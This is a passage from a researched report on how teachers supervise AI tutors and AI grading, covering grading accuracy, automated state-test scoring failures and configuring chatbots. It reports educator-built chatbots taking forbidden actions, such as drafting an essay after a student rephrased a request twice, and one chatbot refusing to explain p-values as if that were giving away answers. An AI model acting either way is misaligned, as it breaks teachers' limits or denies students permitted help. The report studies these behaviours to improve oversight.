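A large British pilot has raised the same suspicion. Jisc, a nonprofit that provides digital services to UK colleges and universities, began testing AI marking tools in 2025. Its *AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot early stage reflections* (2025) lists 14 colleges and 21 universities trying three marking platforms. Participants could largely decide how to use the tools, but a human had to oversee any marking or feedback by AI.

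Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) identifies two ways human oversight of AI marking could become meaningless. A marker who reads the AI's detailed assessment first may be steered by it instead of judging the work independently. A marker might also just glance at the student's work and the AI's feedback before clicking "next".

The institutions joined the pilot to reduce their workload, but a marker who carefully reviews both the student's work and the AI's feedback may save little or no time. Skimming is therefore a sensible response to how the job is set up, and Jisc doesn't attribute it to laziness. Jisc suggests that markers make their own notes before they see the AI's feedback, which would at least give them something to compare it with.

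These concerns are better understood as participants' experience, although Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) presents them as initial results of a major trial. Jisc collected them through community sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations. It asks whether markers might just glance at the AI's marking and click to approve it, but does not present this as a finding. Its account gives no figures for how long markers spent on each piece of work or how many AI errors they missed.

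## Can an AI tutor be left to grade students' work?

An AI tutor can reasonably score practice work on its own when the questions have definite answers and students can ask a teacher to review the score. The evidence doesn't support letting it decide official grades. An AI grader whose scores closely match human scores on average can still give a good essay a zero, and the checks that schools and states rely on don't always catch the error.

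### How a language model applies a rubric

Grading software gives an AI model the question, the student's answer, a rubric listing what earns marks, and often a worked solution. The model then generates a score, usually with an explanation. Small differences in the rubric's wording can change the score.

*Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI grader applying a rubric too literally in university courses in Brussels. Students had to factorise a fraction and cancel the common part. An early rubric gave 4 points out of 10 "for factoring correctly", and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 awarded them whenever a student had factorised anything, even if the factorisation was irrelevant to the problem. A human grader would probably have understood what the rubric meant. The researchers got more stable scores by splitting each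 solution into steps worth two or three points, listing other acceptable methods and removing vague phrases such as "partial credit".

### Measuring agreement with human graders

Researchers usually test an AI grader by comparing its scores with human ones. *Exact agreement* is the share of answers that receive the same score from both. The *average gap* is how far apart the two scores are on average. *Rank correlation* measures how closely the AI's ranking of the answers matches the human ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, with 0 meaning no relationship.

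A common measure for essays is *quadratic weighted kappa*, or QWK:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the AI's scores match the human scores no better than if they were paired at random. Because the formula squares the gap between each pair of scores, one error of 8 marks counts as much as 64 errors of 1 mark.

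Suppose 100 students take a test marked out of 10, and 20 deserve a 2, 20 a 4, and so on up to 10. One AI grader scores 97 students correctly but gives zero to three who deserve an 8. Another gives 12 students one mark too many and 12 one mark too few.

| Measure | Grader with 3 severe errors | Grader with 24 small errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact agreement | 97% | 76% |
| Average gap | 0.24 marks | 0.24 marks |
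| QWK | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Largest error | 8 marks | 1 mark |

Both graders have the same average gap, and the one that failed three good students has the higher exact agreement. QWK correctly ranks that grader lower, but its score of 0.89 still looks excellent. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, sets two thresholds for total essay scores. QWK must be at least 0.7, and the machine's average must be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. The grader that failed three good students would meet both thresholds.

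### Accuracy depends on the task

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human marking of several kinds of physics work. It tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although only three could mark the plots. The table gives the range across models, with gaps as a percentage of the available marks.

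| Work | AI's average gap from human marks | Human markers' own average gap | AI's rank correlation with humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University exam questions, no solution supplied | 20–25% | Not measured | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| School and textbook questions, no solution supplied | 9–19% | 5% | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same questions, correct solution supplied | 7–11% | 5% | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Plots from coding assignments | 6–10% | 3–7% | 0.84 to 0.91 |
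| Short essays, no guidance | 10–25% | 7% | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Short essays, guidance and scored examples | 3–6% | 7% | −0.02 to 0.11 |

The models did well where the work had features a marker could check, such as a numerical answer or labelled axes. The results for exam, school and textbook questions may be too favourable, because the "student" answers came from older AI models. Yeadon and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound on real performance. Newer models have also replaced the ones that did the marking.

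With scored example essays in the prompt, the models came closer to the average human mark than human markers came to each other, but they still couldn't rank the essays as the humans did. Both can be true because the examples showed the models roughly where marks usually fall, and a grader that gives every essay about 65 will be close to most human marks without distinguishing good essays from bad ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise the small gap, but a school couldn't tell from it whether the best writers get the best grades.

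The human markers didn't agree on an order either, and the correlation between any two of them averaged only 0.05, so this test can't show that AI marks essays worse than a person does. Other essay tasks have produced better results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies of essay scoring by language models and found agreement with humans mostly between 0.30 and 0.80. That range is too wide for a school to assume that a good result on one assignment will hold for another.

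The physics study also found severe errors that all five models shared. On the 1,151 school and textbook questions, every model gave full marks to 13 answers that the human graders gave zero, and zero to 9 answers that the humans gave full marks. Supplying the correct solution cut the first kind of error from 13 to 2, but the second kind rose from 9 to 12. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The answer key gave 9.4 yards, and without the key all five models rejected an answer of 9.361.

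Mistakes in the answer key are even worse. When Yeadon and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong solutions, the average gap rose to between 22% and 38%, because the models marked down correct answers that didn't match the key. One mistake in a teacher's key could therefore affect the whole class's marks.

### Earlier work can shift a later grade

If a teacher pastes thirty essays one by one into a single chat, each prompt includes the earlier essays and their grades, which can influence the next score. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on graduate students' reports about software engineering research. Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 reports separately, then in one continuous session in alphabetical order, and again in reverse order.

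The model's grades in the continuous sessions differed significantly from those it gave when grading reports separately, and the students' ranking changed too. Consistency between the separate grades and those from the alphabetical session was 0.37, where 1 is perfect. When the same model repeatedly graded all 180 reports separately, consistency never fell below 0.67.

It is less certain that separate grading is more accurate. Separate grading put more of the reports that humans had graded low into its bottom fifth, but the published percentages fit a difference of only one or two reports out of 12. Still, a student's grade shouldn't depend on whose work came earlier in the chat, and a new session for each essay is an easy precaution. Averaging repeated runs is not a substitute, since Zhou and colleagues found that averaging three separate runs for each of two models didn't consistently bring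 the grades closer to the human ones.

### A verified workflow for handwritten maths

In Brussels, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues built a grading process that requires a person to check every score. They used it for six ten-minute tests, which together could add at most one point to a final exam grade out of 20.

1. Students write their answers by hand in boxes on a standard sheet.
2. Staff scan the sheets, and software cuts out each answer and removes anything that identifies the student.
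3. GPT-5.1 grades each answer five times independently, using the question, a worked solution and a detailed rubric.
4. The software takes the highest of the five scores as provisional and flags answers whose scores vary a lot.
5. A human grader sees the answer, the five scores, the model's reasoning and any flag, then accepts or changes the provisional score.

Taking the highest score protects students from an unfairly low grade, but makes an undeservedly high one more likely. Removing names also hides the details about students that can bias written feedback.

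Six experienced graders who tried the process took 23% less time than when grading by hand. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 41%, so the true saving could be negligible or large. In two of the 12 comparisons the graders were slower with AI, both times when they used it before grading the same question by hand. The timings covered only the grading, not the repeated work of refining the rubrics.

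In about 3% of cases, GPT-5.1 and the human grader differed by more than any two human graders did. The human check is meant to catch these errors. The researchers found no threshold for the automatic flags that reliably separated real errors from harmless variation, so a grader who read only the flagged answers would have missed some mistakes.

Human graders may also have missed some severe errors, which the 3% figure would leave out. When graders could see the AI's score, their typical disagreement shrank, while their average disagreement stayed about the same. The researchers say this is consistent with anchoring, in which the first number someone sees pulls their own judgment towards it.

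### Teachers who valued the comments but not the scores

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, studied the 19 teachers who tried the grading feature in the Colleague AI pilot. The teachers often praised its written comments as a useful first draft but found its scores inconsistent. The software scored some students out of 20 on a marine biology teacher's 10-point assessment. An engineering teacher said it "took points off for things not in the rubric".

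Scores and comments sometimes conflicted. One English teacher's students asked why the comments were so positive when the score was so low. Of the 13 teachers who returned a survey, 57% called the comments clear and actionable, while 18% called them incorrect or misleading, with each teacher weighted equally.

The group was small and made up of volunteers, and the researchers logged only two mentions of inconsistent grading in their interviews, discussions and surveys. But the distinction between commenting and grading makes sense, because a comment can help a student even if it overlooks something, whereas a score has to mean the same thing for everyone in the class.

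When a science teacher asked a class whether AI could grade all their work, the students all said no, because they wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions. They did like the idea of using AI to check their work before handing it in.

### How Texas divides the grading

State tests offer far more evidence on machine grading with partial human review. Texas uses an automated scoring engine rather than a chatbot. Its developers program it with thousands of answers that people have scored, and it predicts the score a person would give. In spring 2024 it scored 9.69 million written answers, and human scorers read 28.2% of them.

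| Why an answer went to a human | Share of all answers |
| --- | --- |
| Random selection | 9.6% |
| Unusual features, such as many unfamiliar words | 2.3% |
| Low confidence in the machine's score | 16.4% |

The human scorers don't see the machine's score, so it can't influence theirs, and their score is final. The Texas Education Agency reports that the engine's scores agreed less closely with human scores on the low-confidence answers, which suggests that the routing picks out answers the machine scores badly. A mistake the machine makes with high confidence can get human review before results go out only if the answer falls in the random tenth.

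The engine automatically gives a zero to any essay that has eight words or fewer, or that mostly copies the passage or the question. About 16% of third-graders' essays received a zero under these and similar rules. Many probably deserved it, but no one read them to check before the scores became final.

New Zealand sends more work to human markers. The country's qualifications authority, NZQA, reports in *May 2025 Automated text scoring results* that humans marked the responses of 20,128 students, more than 36% of those who took a national writing assessment. NZQA also uses a second scoring model, which it built itself, to help check the marks, according to an outside review (NZCER, 2026).

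### How Massachusetts missed 1,400 faulty scores

In 2025 a temporary technical fault caused an automated system to misgrade about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on Massachusetts's MCAS tests. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some scores didn't match the students' essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, regraded three of them. Two were off by one or two points, and the third had received 0 out of 7 when she thought it deserved a 6.

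The district alerted the state's education department, DESE, which had released preliminary results so that schools could report problems. The testing contractor, Cognia, then found and rescored the affected essays, and the state says it resolved the issue in early August. ClassCloud, an AI company that writes a newsletter for schools, reports that Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that students had lost points for quoting the passage without quotation marks.

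The state already had a human check. DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* explains that the machine gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and trained people give a second score to 10% of them. If that 10% was a random sample, it should have contained about 140 of the faulty essays, and the chance that it contained none is practically zero.

DESE didn't explain in its public statement or its description of the scoring process why the check didn't flag the errors. The state may have tracked overall agreement between human and machine scores rather than individual discrepancies. Suppose the scores normally match on 70% of the 75,000 essays in the check. Even if all 140 faulty essays became new mismatches, agreement would fall only to 69.8%, a drop nobody would notice. If every gap of four or more points had gone to a supervisor, the state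 could have caught a zero that should have been a six.

The sample may also not have been random, or the fault might have altered scores after the human check. People might have corrected individual essays without anyone asking why the machine had failed. DESE doesn't say how it selects the 10% or how large a disagreement triggers an investigation, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

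Careful testing might not have prevented the failure. A report to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) shows that the state had been studying automated scoring since at least 2018. Such tests measure how well a working system scores essays, but they can't show that it will keep working.

### Who should decide a grade of record

Machine grading can save time and labor. One English teacher in the Colleague AI pilot usually took two to three weeks to return written work, too late for students to make good use of the comments. A Texas state spokesperson said that hand-grading essays would take four to five times as many scorers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026).

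Human grades are also a flawed standard. Three people marked the school and textbook questions in the physics study, and all three agreed on only 77% of them, although most were worth one or two marks. Uto (2026) points out in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* that errors in human scores limit how closely any machine can match those scores. A machine that doesn't fully agree with one teacher may still be at least as accurate as a second teacher.

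But a machine's errors can spread further than a teacher's. A tired teacher might misjudge a few essays in one class, while a single machine fault in Massachusetts affected students in 145 districts. A teacher can also explain a grade to a student and take account of things that aren't on the page. These seem better reasons to have a person decide grades of record than any claim that people are always more accurate.

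Teachers need to do more than click to accept the AI's suggested score, especially since those in the Greek experiment corrected harsh scores less fully when they believed an AI had given them. Massachusetts has a stronger check in grade 10, where a machine and a person each score every essay. Similarly, a teacher could grade an essay before looking at the AI's score, then reread it if the two scores are far apart. This saves no grading time, but it can catch mistakes by either the teacher or the AI.

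An AI tutor can score a practice quiz immediately if the score doesn't count toward the final grade, because waiting for a teacher may harm the student more than an occasional error would.

### The right to appeal

Students need a way to challenge a grade because no check catches everything. Schools may use it heavily, as they have in Texas. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported that more schools were questioning the state's computer grading. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the same reporting, requests to rescore reading answers rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. Human scorers handled all of the 2026 requests and raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. Rescoring also raised the state ratings of 11 districts, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring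 STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026).

The machine had originally graded 58% of the answers whose scores went up. Humans had graded the other 42%, though they grade only about a quarter of all answers. These figures don't show which grader is more accurate, because Texas sends humans the answers that are hardest to score and schools choose which scores to challenge. But they do show the need for an appeals process, whether a machine or a human does the grading.

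Appeals are also a poor measure of how often a grader makes mistakes. The number of corrected scores doubled in 2026 while requests tripled, so a smaller share of requests succeeded. That share would fall if schools had started to challenge more doubtful cases, whether or not the grading had got worse.

People appeal a score only if they have a reason to question it. The teacher in Lowell could compare the essays with the results and knew what those students could do. A student who receives only a number has much less information to judge it by, and one whose score is too high has no reason to complain.

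## Can teachers control content by setting limits in advance?

Teachers have good control over worksheets, quizzes and lesson plans because they can read and correct them before class. They have much less control over what an AI tutor writes during a conversation, since beforehand they can only give it instructions and test it. About one in six of 900 real conversations with chatbots that college educators had configured included something the instructions explicitly forbade.

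### What teachers corrected before class

In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026) followed seven American middle-school maths teachers who used ChatGPT to rewrite word problems from their usual curriculum around their students' interests, such as food, sport and video games. The teachers ended up with 143 problems for their 521 students.

ChatGPT's first version often needed work. After their opening requests, the teachers sent another 415 prompts. In many, they only swapped one brand or celebrity for another, but in 64 they asked for a more realistic setting, and in others they corrected impossible quantities such as half a coin. One problem had 13-year-olds shopping for curtain rods. When ChatGPT changed another problem from a plane to a car, the teacher had to ask for a driver who obeyed the speed limit. Teachers also objected to a scenario that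 tracked a person's weight.

Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* describes the best-known mistake from this research. The AI suggested Minecraft for a lesson on circles, radius and diameter, but Minecraft's world is made of square blocks and has no true circles, which a teacher who has played the game would notice immediately. Some of the teachers were asking ChatGPT what teenagers like because they didn't know themselves, so they would have had trouble checking its answers.

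In a follow-up study, *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation*, Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues (2026) gave eight teachers a tool that first ran automated checks on each problem. The teachers accepted 166 of 212 problems unchanged, and the researchers saw no teacher find a mathematical error in a final version. One teacher did notice that a circle problem had lost its circles and become an ordinary proportion question. However, some faults evidently got past the teachers, because 18 comments from students described the maths as unclear, including one that said "the problem itself didn't make sense".

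### How often AI-written materials are wrong

Recent error rates for school materials are scarce, and the available figures measure different things. Ikram, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems*, had GPT-5.2 rewrite 600 homework problems. Few of the results were unsolvable. The most common faults were unrealistic details and a poor fit with students' lives. For example, a problem about a pizza slice measuring 7 inches from tip to crust was rewritten to be about a basketball court whose centre circle had a radius of 7 inches. The calculations still work, but the circle is far too small for a real court.

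An AI program judged whether the problems were solvable, so it may have missed some errors. Ikram and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers reported mathematical errors in about 10% of cases. A percentage for authenticity would mean little, because three human raters agreed on it barely more than chance would predict.

In *StudentBench*, students could dispute the answers to AI-written practice problems. They disputed about 11% of the answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any model compared. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because some of those students were probably wrong and other students may have accepted false answers.

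A teacher can catch most errors of this kind by working through each problem before handing it out. One careful review can also serve many classrooms. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) describes a lesson-planning system for low-resource schools. Curators check the AI's plans, mainly for accuracy and general usefulness, and teachers then adapt them to their own classes.

Personalisation makes this kind of checking harder. In both Walkington studies, students wanted problems about their own favourite game or singer, and one student's favourite singer was another's least favourite. A teacher can't write a version for everyone. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* reports Walkington as saying that adapting AI output takes as much effort as it did three years ago. An AI tutor can write a separate problem for each student during the lesson, but then no teacher reads it before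 the student does.

### How a teacher configures a tutor

Most of the tools for shaping a conversation in advance work by adding text to the model's prompt.

- *Written instructions* describe the tutor's purpose, role and teaching method, such as offering a hint before an explanation.
- *Source documents* give the tutor course material to work from. The software splits each file into short passages, finds those closest in meaning to the student's question and adds them to the prompt.
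- *Forbidden topics and actions* are usually further instructions, such as "Do not answer off-topic questions."
- *A preview* lets the teacher chat with the tutor as a student would, then revise the instructions.

The model can still contradict any of this text, so limits enforced by the software itself are more dependable. For example, a student can't get around a hard time limit by persuading the model.

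### What 27 teachers specified

In workshops in summer 2026, Riahi and colleagues studied how 27 middle-school teachers from two US states configured chatbots. After a 20-minute introduction, the teachers had about an hour to build and test a chatbot. They wrote most of their instructions in two boxes, one for the chatbot's purpose and one for its rules.

In the rules box, 24 teachers described a teaching strategy and 21 mentioned course material, but only 14 set boundaries, such as not giving direct answers. Six set boundaries in the purpose box, so at least seven teachers set none in either box. Hardly any teachers specified the format or length of replies.

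Ten university instructors interviewed for *Bespoke Bots* (Hou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also put course material and teaching strategy first. Their other priorities varied, even between courses taught by the same person, so a school probably can't write one configuration that suits every class.

Riahi and colleagues then compared each chatbot's replies with its teacher's instructions.

| Did the chatbot... | Passed, out of 27 |
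| --- | --- |
| respond properly to the message? | 24 (88.9%) |
| keep the intended character and tone? | 22 (81.5%) |
| follow the teacher's rules? | 19 (70.4%) |
| serve the stated purpose? | 16 (59.3%) |

The score for rules is generous, because a chatbot could pass by following most of them. A tutor that gave away an answer against instructions might still have passed. The score for purpose may be too harsh, since a purpose such as planning a science project covers a whole activity and a single reply can serve only part of it. An AI judge did most of the scoring. The messages came from teachers trying out their own chatbots, so the study can't show how the chatbots would behave with students.

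Whether the chatbot followed a teacher's limits also depended on the model. One teacher told the chatbot not to give the answer and found that "the one model gave the answer and the other didn't".

### What happened with real users

In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 35 chatbots that college educators had built and shared, mostly with students. Across 900 conversations, the chatbots skipped a step required by their instructions in 53.8%, took a forbidden action in 16.6% and gave false content in 10.1%. The 53.8% figure may be somewhat inflated, because 28% of the conversations ended after a single exchange, before the chatbot could reach later steps such as a closing summary.

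If each student in a class of 30 had one conversation, a rate of 16.6% would mean about five saw the tutor do something their teacher had forbidden. The rate in a school could be quite different, because all the users were adults and five chatbots accounted for more than half the conversations.

The educators' own tests had a median length of 1.3 minutes, compared with 3.2 minutes for real users' conversations. A test that short can show whether a tutor introduces itself properly, but not how it handles a persistent student. As an example of a forbidden action, the researchers describe a chatbot that is told never to write a student's essay but produces a full draft after the student rephrases the request twice. A useful preview would include this kind of repeated request and last as long as a real session.

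Better instructions help. The researchers took ten of the chatbots and added prompts aimed at the most common failures, an opening introduction and a stored list of what the teacher expected students to do. They randomly assigned 200 college students to the original or the improved versions.

| Share of conversations with... | Original | With added instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a skipped step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
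| a forbidden action | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| false content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| the answer given too early | 6.0% | 9.8% |

The drop in false content suggests that general instructions to check facts and reasoning can prevent some errors no teacher could have listed beforehand. With only 100 students in each group, the rise in early answers could be chance, or it could be a side effect of telling the chatbots to ask fewer questions. The participants played the part of students for a few minutes, and the experiment didn't measure learning.

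### Long conversations and long lists of rules

A teacher's instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows, so they make up a shrinking share of the text the model uses to generate its reply. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) gives this as a possible reason why models stray from their instructions, and describes earlier research that found significant drift within eight rounds.

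In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations. When the models had one rule to follow, average accuracy fell by 26% from the first turn to the last. It fell by 38% with three rules given at the start, and by 63% when the user added the rules one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with one rule, but 25% and 40% in the two harder tests. When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its starting level. Repeating a tutor's rules partway through a long session might therefore help, although the researchers didn't test repetition.

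In shorter conversations, the number of rules seems to matter more than the number of turns. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found no detectable effect of conversation length between four and ten turns. But most models succeeded only about a third as often with three rules at once as with one. The rules were deliberately hard, such as using certain keywords a set number of times, so a teacher's limit like "talk only about fractions" should be easier to follow. Newer models may also do better on both tests.

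Drift is unlikely to explain most of the failures in *EduWild*, because the median conversation had only seven messages. It is a greater concern for a tutor that helps a student through an hour of homework. Each rule a teacher adds may prevent one kind of failure but make the other rules harder for the model to follow, so a few important rules are probably better than a page of them.

### Are advance limits cheaper than checking each message?

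If 30 students each receive 20 replies, a teacher who approves every reply in advance has to read 600 messages, but only has to write a rule once. This is a good reason to set limits even when someone will also read the messages. A new course or a new model requires more testing, but this work grows far more slowly than the number of messages.

Setting limits in advance reduces a teacher's oversight work only for errors that the limits prevent. Limits work best against behaviour a teacher can describe beforehand, such as wandering off topic, solving the whole problem or using a method the class hasn't learned. They do little to prevent a misquoted answer or a wrong diagnosis, because these errors depend on what a particular student has just written. They also would not reveal that English learners were getting less help with their arguments than their classmates were.

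Rules can also cause errors. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is allowed to explain concepts but refuses to say what a p-value is, because it treats the explanation as giving away an answer. A teacher who never reads the conversations might assume the rule is working because the chatbot gives no forbidden answers.

Schools can avoid part of the problem by having the tutor write less during the conversation. A teacher could approve a bank of practice questions and worked solutions before the lesson, and the tutor could choose from it without rewriting anything. Eedi already does this with its human-written hints. The tutor would still generate its explanations live, but it could no longer invent a faulty question or answer key during a lesson.

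## How much work does supervising an AI tutor take?

Reading every message an AI tutor sends to one class can take most of a lesson. Summaries, alerts and random samples cut that to minutes only because the teacher leaves most messages unread. The Eedi trial's researchers made only one direct comparison, an informal exercise with six tutors. It found that an online tutor could handle about 16% more chats an hour when supervising an AI than when writing every message.

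### The reading load in one lesson

Suppose each of 30 students receives eight messages from an AI tutor, about as many as in a supervised chat in the Eedi trial. A teacher who spends ten seconds on each of the 240 messages needs 40 minutes to read them all. Ten seconds is enough to read about 40 words at an ordinary pace, but it leaves no time to look up what the student answered, so the teacher could easily miss a misquotation like "Certain".

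Corrections take longer still. Eedi's tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, and *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that the median change altered 59 characters. A teacher who edited at the same rate would change about 61 of the 240 messages. At 20 seconds per edit, that adds another 20 minutes, which uses up the rest of the hour. Students also have to wait for the teacher to approve each reply. If all 30 write at once, the last one gets a reply after five minutes, even if the teacher edits nothing.

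The table shows how the load changes if the teacher reads less. It assumes 20 seconds for each summary.

| What the teacher reads | Amount per lesson | Time | AI messages left unread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every message | 240 messages | 40 minutes | None |
| A summary of each chat | 30 summaries | 10 minutes | 240 |
| Summaries, then three chats in full | 30 summaries and 24 messages | 14 minutes | 216 |
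| A random 5% sample | 12 messages | 2 minutes | 228 |
| Chats that trigger a safety alert | Usually none | Usually none | Nearly all |

A teacher with five such lessons a day would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to read everything, but only 10 minutes to read the samples.

Teachers can also reduce the load by keeping chats short. Mike Kentz, an educator who grades students' conversations with AI, caps them at around ten messages to keep the grading manageable, according to EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence*. A cap makes it more realistic to read chats in full, but it may end a chat before a struggling student understands the problem.

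### How many chats can one tutor supervise?

The Eedi trial couldn't measure how much time supervision saved, because tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and writing their own messages within the same hour. The researchers therefore ran a simulation afterwards.

1. Six tutors did their usual job while six others played the students.
2. The working tutors wrote every message themselves in one test and supervised LearnLM's drafts in another.
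3. The "students" opened a new chat every minute.
4. The test stopped when a tutor pressed a "HELP" button or a "student" saw more than a minute of inactivity. The researchers then counted the open chats.

They combined this count with the average length of a chat to estimate how many chats a tutor could complete in an hour:

chats per hour = (60 / minutes per chat) × chats open at once

| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
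| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per chat | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Chats open at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Chats per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per chat | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Tutors kept about 50% more chats open at once when LearnLM drafted the messages, but each chat took 31% longer, which used up most of the gain. The cost per chat fell by 13.6%. Nearly all of the cost was the tutor's pay, which the researchers put at £35.29 an hour. The AI cost less than half a penny per chat.

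The gain in chats per hour would have disappeared if the six tutors had managed three fewer open chats between them. They averaged 3.5 each, or 21 in total, and a total of 18 would have lowered the average to 3.0. The paper gives no margin of error for the estimate, and it is inconsistent about whether the chat lengths came from the simulation or the main trial.

The researchers also counted open chats when each tutor could no longer keep up, and the hourly figures assume that a tutor could work at that limit for an hour. The students were played by colleagues who knew how tutoring chats usually go, while a real 13-year-old might wander off or type something confusing. The exercise measured how many chats tutors could keep going but did not measure how many of LearnLM's errors they caught under that pressure.

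The researchers acknowledge most of these limitations, calling the simulation an informal test and saying a proper study would assign separate groups of tutors to each job. The tutors' impressions are consistent with the simulation, since 14 of the 17 chose "supporting multiple students at the same time" as LearnLM's most useful feature. That makes some gain in capacity plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

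### A tutor at a screen and a teacher in a classroom

Even if the figures are right, they apply to tutors whose whole job is answering chats. If each tutor handles 3.5 chats at once, a school would need nine of them to supervise 30 students chatting at the same time. Eedi needs fewer because it opens a chat only after a student gets a question wrong.

A teacher supervising an AI tutor also has to explain the task, answer questions and notice when students stop working. Researchers call this coordination of students, activities and tools during a lesson *orchestration*. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that classroom technology can add to this work by giving teachers more to monitor and more decisions to make.

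During the 40 minutes at the screen, the teacher also isn't walking around the room to keep students working, and the price per chat doesn't account for that.

### Estimated and measured savings

The largest claims about AI and teachers' time come from surveys. Walton Family Foundation's *The AI Dividend* (2025) uses a Gallup poll of more than 2,000 American teachers and reports that those who use AI at least weekly save an average of 5.9 hours a week, or six weeks over a school year. Only 32% of teachers use it that often. Fortune (2025) describes the hours saved as the teachers' own estimates, which means teachers had to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI.

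*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-week randomised trial with 259 science teachers at 68 schools. In the second half of the trial, teachers asked to use ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing lessons for Years 7 and 8, while those asked not to use AI spent 81.5 minutes. A panel of experts who didn't know which materials had involved ChatGPT found no evidence of a difference in quality.

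That is a saving of 25 minutes a week, or 31%. The trial covered only part of each teacher's timetable, so the 25 minutes can't be compared directly with the survey's 5.9 hours. But at a rate of 31%, a teacher would need 19 hours of similar work every week to save 5.9 hours. NFER, the research organisation that ran the trial, points out that the teachers used ChatGPT 3.5, so newer models may save more.

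Neither figure is a good guide to the work of supervising an AI tutor, because teachers already prepare lessons and grade, and AI can make both faster. The Brussels graders who checked every AI score took 23% less time than when grading by hand. Reading an AI tutor's 240 individual messages per lesson is new work, since few teachers wrote that many themselves before AI tutors existed. It takes up the teacher's time without saving any, though students may get much more help in return.

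### The work of repairing AI output

Time-saving estimates can also leave out the work of making AI output usable. Neil Selwyn, Marita Ljungqvist and Anders Sonesson interviewed 57 secondary teachers in Sweden and Australia for *When the Prompting Stops*. All had used generative AI and felt confident about using it in future. Mishra's *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* quotes the researchers' finding that teachers were "amending, rewriting, reworking and sometimes completely replacing" what the AI produced. One teacher complained that the AI produced general lesson plans that needed a lot of modification because it "doesn't know my students".

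Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn (2026) develop their argument in *Fixing teachers' problems?*, a later article based on interviews with Swedish teachers. They compare this effort to maintenance and repair work, which often goes unnoticed when it succeeds, and argue that it draws on experience and tacit knowledge that can't be reduced to training data. That may be too pessimistic about some of the repairs. Eedi is already testing a tutor that receives each student's history, which would supply part of the missing context, though the tutor still wouldn't know that a student slept badly or has just fallen out with a friend.

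Interviews can show what repair work involves, but not how many minutes it takes or whether it cancels out the time saved. Not every teacher does this work. In *Efficient ≠ Good*, Kirschner discusses usage data in which the median conversation between a teacher and an AI contained two prompts from the teacher. He sees this as delegation rather than thoughtful dialogue. But teachers could still be doing a lot of repair work, because the chat doesn't record changes made elsewhere, such as rewriting half of a worksheet in a document.

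Mishra worries most about new teachers, who may not know enough to see what needs fixing. If so, some of the teachers who report saving the most time could be those who check the least.

Mistakes are also harder to correct during a live chat than in a worksheet, which a teacher can fix once for the whole class before the lesson. Correcting one chat helps only one student.

### Do summaries reduce the reading?

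Teachers in workshops run by Riahi and colleagues wanted to see which students were ahead, behind or struggling, without excessive monitoring or more information than they could use. Colleague AI's conversation summaries and reports on each class and student were meant to meet this need.

Liu and colleagues say that the class reports saved teachers "hours of scanning", but they give no measurements of reading time with and without the reports. They did ask teachers to rate more than 140 of the conversation summaries.

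| Question about the summary | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Was it easy to understand? | Yes for 90% |
| Did it match the facts of the conversation? | Yes for about two thirds |
| Did it need no changes on any of five measures? | Yes for half |

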